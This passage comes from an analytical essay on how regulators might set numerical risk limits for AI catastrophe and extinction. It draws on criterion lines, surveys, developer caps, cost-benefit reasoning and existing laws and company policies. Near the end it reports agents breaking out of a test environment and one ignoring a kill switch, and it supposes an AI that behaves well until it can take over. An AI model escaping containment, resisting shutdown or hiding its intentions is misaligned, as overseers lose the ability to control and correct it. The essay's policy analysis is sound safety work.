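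Part of the argument still applies, because people also react to risks before anything has happened. HSE notes that the public increasingly demands a justification for risks that could be catastrophic or irreversible, or could threaten future generations, such as those from toxic waste. Years of fear and political conflict over AI would be a harm, and so would the reaction to a takeover that people narrowly stopped. But these harms depend on how worried people are, and nothing suggests that they grow with the square of a hypothetical death toll.

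### Are large losses worse than proportional?

The other common argument comes from the theory of risk aversion. Kent bases his objection to the collider reviews on it. He assumes that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death, and defends this by comparing it with insurance, which people buy even though insurers expect to profit.

The comparison with money is imperfect. One large loss to a family is worse than many small losses shared among many families, because losing a franc hurts more when a family has few left. But a person who dies with a thousand others loses as much as a person who dies alone. If an accident that kills a thousand people is more than a thousand times worse than one that kills a single person, the extra harm must fall on other people, such as those in a town that has lost its doctors. Høj's advice to estimate such harms directly makes sense here,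 but these harms also disappear when no one is left to suffer them. Kent's principle therefore supports a slope of at least 1 but gives no reason to choose 2 at the far end of the plot.

### The people who would never be born

The strongest reason to treat extinction as a special case is that it would prevent future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would end human history. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord similarly argues that extinction would destroy humanity's whole long-term potential.

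Kent roughly estimates the loss at 10^17 future lives, assuming that about 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next billion years and that each would live for 100 years. Counting these lives lowers his limit on catastrophe from 10^-15 to 10^-22 a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives 10^16 lives as a conservative figure.

On this view, harm grows in proportion to the death toll up to the last few survivors and then jumps at N = H, so no single slope can represent it. If L is the number of future lives lost, a line that was risk-neutral elsewhere would have the value C/(H + L) at H. Using a steeper slope to reach the same limit would also tighten the limit on smaller accidents that don't threaten future generations. With L at 10^16, a line that starts at 10^-2 would need a slope of about 1.6 to reach the right height at H, which would make it 70 times stricter than the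 slope-1 line at 1,000 deaths.

The table uses C = 10^-2 and the worked example's extinction frequency of 10^-4 a year.

| View of extinction | Harm, counted in deaths | Limit at H, per year | Worked example's m divided by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad only for those who die | 8 × 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^-12 | 8 × 10^7 |
| Future lives count, but the extinction risk stays at 10^-4 a year for ever | about 8 × 10^11 | about 1.2 × 10^-14 | about 8 × 10^9 |
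| Future lives count, Bostrom's figure | 10^16 | 10^-18 | 10^14 |
| Future lives count, Kent's figure | 10^17 | 10^-19 | 10^15 |

The second row is there because the size of the loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. At a constant extinction risk of 10^-4 a year, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average, enough for about 100 times as many people as are alive today. Kent's figure is 100,000 times higher because he supposes that humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving for as long as the Earth remains habitable. Someone who thinks the world will stay dangerous should therefore set a less strict limit than someone who thinks humanity only has to get through the next century, even if both care equally about future people.

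The first row covers people who think extinction is bad mainly because of what it does to its victims. On this view, killing everyone is only about 1% worse than killing 99% of people, and nothing special happens to the line at H. They can object that someone who is never born isn't harmed by it. Kent raises the same difficulty when he asks "a cost to whom?" He relies on British radiation guidelines, which say that future people deserve at least as much protection as people today. But those guidelines are about protecting people who will exist from being poisoned, and they don't say it is bad if no such people ever exist.

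A jump at H would also be hard to place on an axis of deaths. Parfit and Ord focus on whether humanity can recover, and a thousand scattered survivors might not be able to. An AI that made everyone infertile would end the human species within about a century, but it would not appear on the plot because it would kill nobody.

### What people say when asked

Kent thought that policy on catastrophes should follow the majority view, but that too few people had discussed the question for anyone to know what the majority thought. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the public a version of Parfit's question, lowering the toll of the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, the death of 80% of people, and extinction. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which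 difference was greater, between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

The researchers also varied the question. In one version the victims were zebras, in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, in a third a short text reminded participants about humanity's long-term future, and the last described a long and extremely happy future for humanity unless everyone died. The table shows how many participants thought the second difference was greater.

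| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| A long and very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Most people in the basic version thus answered as Parfit predicted, though he held the opposite view. The researchers concluded that people concentrate on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term consequences. Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37% judging the second difference greater in the basic version and 77% in the version with the very good future. But among people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 24 of 28 judged the second difference greater without any prompting.

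These answers can be turned into limits. Suppose again that harm is the number of deaths, plus L if everyone dies. Killing the first 80% then counts as 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the last 20% counts as 1.6 billion plus L. People who think the first difference is greater must therefore value the lost future at less than 4.8 billion deaths, and their limit at H would be at most 1.6 times stricter than the plain slope-1 line. People who think the second difference is greater value the future at more than 4.8 billion deaths, but that could mean 5 billion or 10^17. A regulator would need to know how much greater they think the second difference is, which the experiment did not ask.

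It is also unclear which version of the question a regulator should use. The version with the reminder seems fair, since it only points out a consequence people may have missed. The version with the happy future assumes the future will be wonderful, which nobody knows. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans expected the future to be about as good as the present.

Surveys that ask for a threshold directly don't help much either. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual chance was 5%. In China the figures were 40% and 15%. A risk can be intolerable without being the highest priority, so 30% isn't a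 criterion line, but it is far above one in 800 billion a year.

In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some participants the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people before asking about extinction. Anyone who weighs risks by expected deaths should give a threshold for extinction 8,000 times lower than the one for the city. The extra question lowered the median threshold for extinction only from 20% to 9.5%, and it didn't make participants more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or education. If people's thresholds have so little effect on their priorities, fitting a slope to them would be unwise.

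### A loss without limit

Some people would reject every number in the table of views because they think humanity might last forever or that no count of deaths could express the loss of the species. In the formula, this means letting L grow without bound, so the limit C/(H + L) shrinks to zero and any extinction frequency above zero fails.

On the plot, the line would drop off the bottom at H. Nobody could show that an activity meets a limit of zero, since every safety argument has some chance of being wrong. The measure v would be infinite for an extinction frequency of 10^-4 a year and also for one of 10^-30, so a reckless developer and an extremely careful one would both fail the test. Expected harm has the same defect, because any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite.

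The alternatives to the activity would also fail the line. A world that never built advanced AI would still face asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, each of which has some chance of killing everyone. Kent points out that scientific research might lead to a discovery that saves a vast number of future lives, and advanced AI might do so too, for example by helping to stop a pandemic. If extinction is infinitely bad, a small chance of preventing it is infinitely good, and subtracting one infinity from the other is undefined.

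Choosing between options based only on which has the lowest total probability of extinction would avoid the infinities, but it would favor a design that lowered that probability from 10^-20 to 10^-21 a year over one that saved a million lives every year.

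## What could take the place of the line?

A regulator who stops extending the criterion line still has to decide how much extinction risk, if any, an AI developer may create. The smallest change is to keep the line for accidents of the size regulators had in mind and set a separate numerical limit on extinction risk.

### A separate cap on extinction

Suppose the line 10^-2/N ends at 1,000 deaths, where it allows a frequency of 10^-5 a year, and a cap allows events that kill more than 1% of humanity at most 10^-6 times a year. On the plot, the limit would slope down to 1,000 deaths, run level to 80 million and then step down to 10^-6. The level stretch needs no extra rule because an F-N curve never rises, so a curve below 10^-5 at 1,000 deaths stays below it at higher death tolls. The cap starts at 1% of humanity so that it also covers takeovers that leave survivors, which Greenblatt considers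 likely.

In the worked example, extinction is 100 times as frequent as this cap allows. A developer that brought the frequency just below 10^-6 would pass at every death toll. But if the line extended to a million deaths, the same developer would fail at about 9,000 deaths and above, for the same reason that the original curve failed at 90 deaths. The regulator therefore has to end the line early or apply it only to ordinary accidents.

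Choosing the number is harder. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, examined how other industries set such limits but proposed no figure for AI. They found that regulators look at the risks people already accept in daily life, copy another industry's limit, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry's limit, but existing limits vary widely. One survey they cite found limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths that ranged from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year.

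Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, does give a figure. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) quotes his argument that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The worked example exceeds those limits by factors of 10,000 and 100,000 respectively. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, or 10% over a century.

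Russell's starting point is stricter than nuclear regulators' limits. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must keep the frequency of reactor core damage below 10^-4 a year and that of a large radioactive release below 10^-6. Russell's figure for a meltdown, given in a column by Koch, is one in a million. If his method started from the American limit on core damage, it would allow an extinction frequency of 10^-5 to 10^-6 a year.

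Russell's limit for extinction is also only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, even though extinction would kill 8 million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 1,000. That corresponds to a criterion line with a slope between 0.14 and 0.29. His figures are better read as a judgement about what is tolerable than as a result derived from nuclear safety. One in 100 million a year does have a natural reference point, since it is about the frequency of asteroid impacts like the one that ended the dinosaurs, as Koch also mentions.

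The main objection to a cap is that nobody could show that a developer meets it, though this objection is stronger against the extended line. If a safety argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10^-4 a year if it were, the flaw contributes 10^-7 a year. That is below a cap of 10^-6 but ten times the looser of Russell's limits. If the risk under a flawed argument were instead 2.9 × 10^-3 a year, as the worried forecasters' median implies, the flaw would contribute about three times the 10^-6 cap. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are still so unreliable that a threshold should inform decisions but not settle them. They also point out that companies already accept some level of risk, without stating it, whenever they release a model.

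### One cap shared among developers

Nuclear limits apply to each reactor, which works because different reactors mostly endanger different people. The world has roughly 400 power reactors. If each just met the American limit on core damage, a core would be damaged somewhere about every 25 years, yet someone living beside one reactor would face little more than that reactor's risk. But the risks from different AI developers add up, because each developer endangers everyone alive.

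The remedy is to set the cap for the whole world and divide it, as the Dutch committee did with its national allowance. With a global cap of 10^-6 a year and five developers, each gets 2 × 10^-7. If one developer caused all of the worked example's extinction risk, its risk would be 500 times its share. If five caused it equally, each one's risk would be 100 times its share. If each developer keeps to its share, the total risk stays within the cap even if their failures are linked, for example because they rely on the same faulty safety method. This is because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

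The plot would show five dots at 8 billion deaths, each with a short mark at 2 × 10^-7, and a sixth dot for the total, with a mark at 10^-6. Without the sixth dot, splitting a company in two would make the industry look safer.

A regulator could divide the cap further, by type of event or by model. American launch regulators did the reverse in 2016. According to Koessler and colleagues, they replaced separate limits of 30 × 10^-6 each for the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 × 10^-6. The total hardly changed, but a rocket company could now accept more of one risk in exchange for less of another. An AI developer with a yearly share of 2 × 10^-7 might likewise use it all on one risky model or split it evenly among four.

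The problem with dividing a cap among developers is that each share depends on how many developers there are. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and an equal share for each would be 6 × 10^-8. A new developer would either reduce everyone else's share or push the total above the cap. The regulator could license a fixed number of developers, but this would protect existing companies from competition, and it would fail if a country outside the scheme had a developer of its own.

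Companies might also prefer to count only their "marginal risk", the amount they add to the risk that exists without them. Koessler and colleagues warn that nobody has settled whether rivals' systems belong in that baseline. If they do, each company can behave recklessly partly because it expects its rivals to. Suppose four companies each had a 50% chance of causing extinction. A fifth, equally dangerous company would add only about 3 percentage points, because in most cases the others would already have killed everyone. A shared cap avoids this by counting each developer's risk as if no other developers existed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found marginal-risk clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

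### Weighing the loss against the benefits

Both kinds of cap leave out AI's possible benefits. Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator should consider benefits when setting a limit, and that AI may need a full cost-benefit analysis because no other industry offers comparable benefits. They found few precedents. In one, maritime regulators used the revenues and safety record of airlines to work out how much social benefit justifies one expected death. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a company may earn little from a fundamental scientific discovery.

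The worked example has 800,000 expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million for preventing a death, AI would have to bring benefits of about £1.3 trillion a year to break even. HSE's rule that operators must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would also be demanding at this value. Halving the frequency of extinction would prevent 400,000 expected deaths a year, so a developer would have to adopt any measure that did so for less than £660 billion a year, or perhaps even one costing up to ten times that.

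Supporters and opponents of faster AI development already make informal versions of this calculation. A commenter in the online discussion *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?* would accept about a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given AI's benefits. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, says in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) that she would expect the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth "whole number percentage risks" (1% or more) of destroying civilisation, even for someone who cares only about people alive now.

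"Sooner" matters because the alternative to taking the risk now may be taking a smaller one later. About 60 million people die each year. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so getting AI a year earlier wouldn't be worth that risk even if AI abolished death the moment it arrived. A one-in-10,000 chance means 800,000 expected deaths, which AI would offset if it reduced the world's deaths by 1.3% in the extra year. Counting only deaths among people alive today, both Barnes and the commenter have a reasonable case.

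Counting future generations changes the result. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction means an expected loss of a trillion lives, which no medical breakthrough could outweigh. AI could still pass the test if it reduced other extinction risks by more than it added. The commenter calls this a major consideration, but it requires estimating how much AI would lower the risks from pandemics or war, which is no easier than estimating the risk from AI itself.

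The main objection is that an AI company's shareholders could collect much of the gain from a risk that falls on everybody, whereas airline passengers choose to fly and get most of the benefit. Russell asks what gives developers the right to risk human extinction "without asking us". Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make this trade-off and can consult the public first. That would help within one country, but people elsewhere would share the risk without having a say.

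A benefit can appear on the plot as a slope-1 line. If AI saved B lives a year, the line B/N would show how often an event with N deaths would have to happen to cancel the whole benefit. With B at 800,000, the line would pass through the worked example's extinction dot. The line is only a guide for a single dot, because the actual test compares the benefit with expected deaths from all events together.

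### Scenarios and capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided using frequencies. Their safety policies describe harms to prevent and set capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them. One example is the ability to give terrorists useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose a tolerable level of risk, then trace the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to deaths. The capability threshold would be the point at which the risk exceeded that level without further safeguards. Decisions would then rely mainly on the capability threshold, because evaluators can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will kill. When they wrote, companies mostly considered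 whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests stating severity in words and probability in numbers as a short-term compromise. Its example is a "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This format suits loss of control better than an axis of deaths does. A regulator could limit the yearly chance that an AI escapes its developer and people can't recover control, and the limit would cover a takeover whether or not anyone died.

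No company had done this when Stelling and colleagues reviewed the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and most scored below 10%. None combined a probability with a severity, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance. The gaps were widest for loss of control. xAI gave a death toll for misuse but no tolerance for loss of control, and Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach a tolerance to its thresholds for misaligned AI, which it called exploratory.

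The scores depend on a demanding benchmark. Its criteria came from a risk management framework by Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. The review also judged published promises, which may differ from what companies do. But the finding that no policy contained a probability doesn't depend on the scoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider review of the literature and reaches the compatible conclusion that emerging AI safety practices often diverge from established risk management.

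### Numbers for deaths, none for probability

Several documents do state a death toll. The last column of the table shows what share of events with that many deaths are extinctions in the worked example.

| Document | What counts as severe or catastrophic | Share that is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 84% |
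| Bill that Anthropic proposed in 2026 | More than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | 84% |
| xAI's policy, for misuse | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | 91% |
| OpenAI's policy | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | over 99% |

On the plot, each definition is a vertical line at its death toll. Events to the right of the line count as catastrophic, whether they kill 200 people or 8 billion. The line doesn't show what frequency is too high, so it can't serve as a criterion line, which needs both a death toll and a frequency.

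The bill would leave that judgement to evaluators and a court. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, independent evaluators would report a danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, and a federal judge would decide whether to stop the model's release. The danger could be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a company losing control of its AI.

None of the reviews of laws, standards and company policies considered here reports a numerical limit on the probability of extinction or loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act, California's law and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without saying what they are. Congress had passed none of its bills on mandatory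 audits and shutdown mechanisms when Tam wrote *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The absence of a numerical limit is well supported but not certain, because a company could have added one in a policy revision after the 2025 review.

The lack of a number for acceptable risk also weakens existing rules. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy. A developer that has never stated how much risk it accepts can't be fined under this rule for exceeding that amount. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, medicine and aviation industries, government agencies define acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet the standard. They describe AI as relying mainly on companies governing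 themselves.

### Refusing until there is evidence of safety

The strictest alternative shifts the burden of proof to developers. Under the rule Russell proposes in Koch's column, they would have to show before deployment that the risk of losing control was below a set threshold. In October 2025 he and about 800 others signed a letter that went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, though it is unlikely to get far without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI capable of causing serious damage to the country's security, without referring to a probability or a death toll.

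Under such a rule, the regulator would refuse the worked example's activity at an estimated frequency of 10^-4 and also at 10^-12 if the estimate were only a guess. The plot would show the highest frequency that the evidence can't exclude. For the analyst who gives 10% weight to 10^-3 a year and 90% to 10^-8, the dot would move up from the mean of 10^-4 to 10^-3. Research that ruled out the higher frequency would lower the dot by a factor of 100,000, so the developer would have a strong reason to pay for it.

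Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that a developer could use as evidence: that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The first gets harder to make as AI improves. The second looks weaker after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and Tom's Hardware reported that one agent failed to respond to a "kill switch" and somebody had to stop it by hand. The third requires knowledge of an AI's goals that would still hold when the AI has more power than it had in testing.

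Company heads object that they can't stop alone. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes each of them wants to "disarm", but that competitors would overtake a company that did and investors would remove its chief executive. This is a reason for a rule that binds everyone, and one chief executive told Russell that only governments could impose it. Russell suggests chips that run only software they can verify as safe, though he expects them to be hard to make.

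Refusal could also prevent the research needed to lift it, because some evidence about an advanced AI can come only from building one. A regulator could respond by approving development in stages, allowing each more capable system only after the developer has shown that the previous one is safe. That would work only if the dangers appeared gradually. If an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, every earlier stage would look safe and the regulator would wrongly approve the last one.
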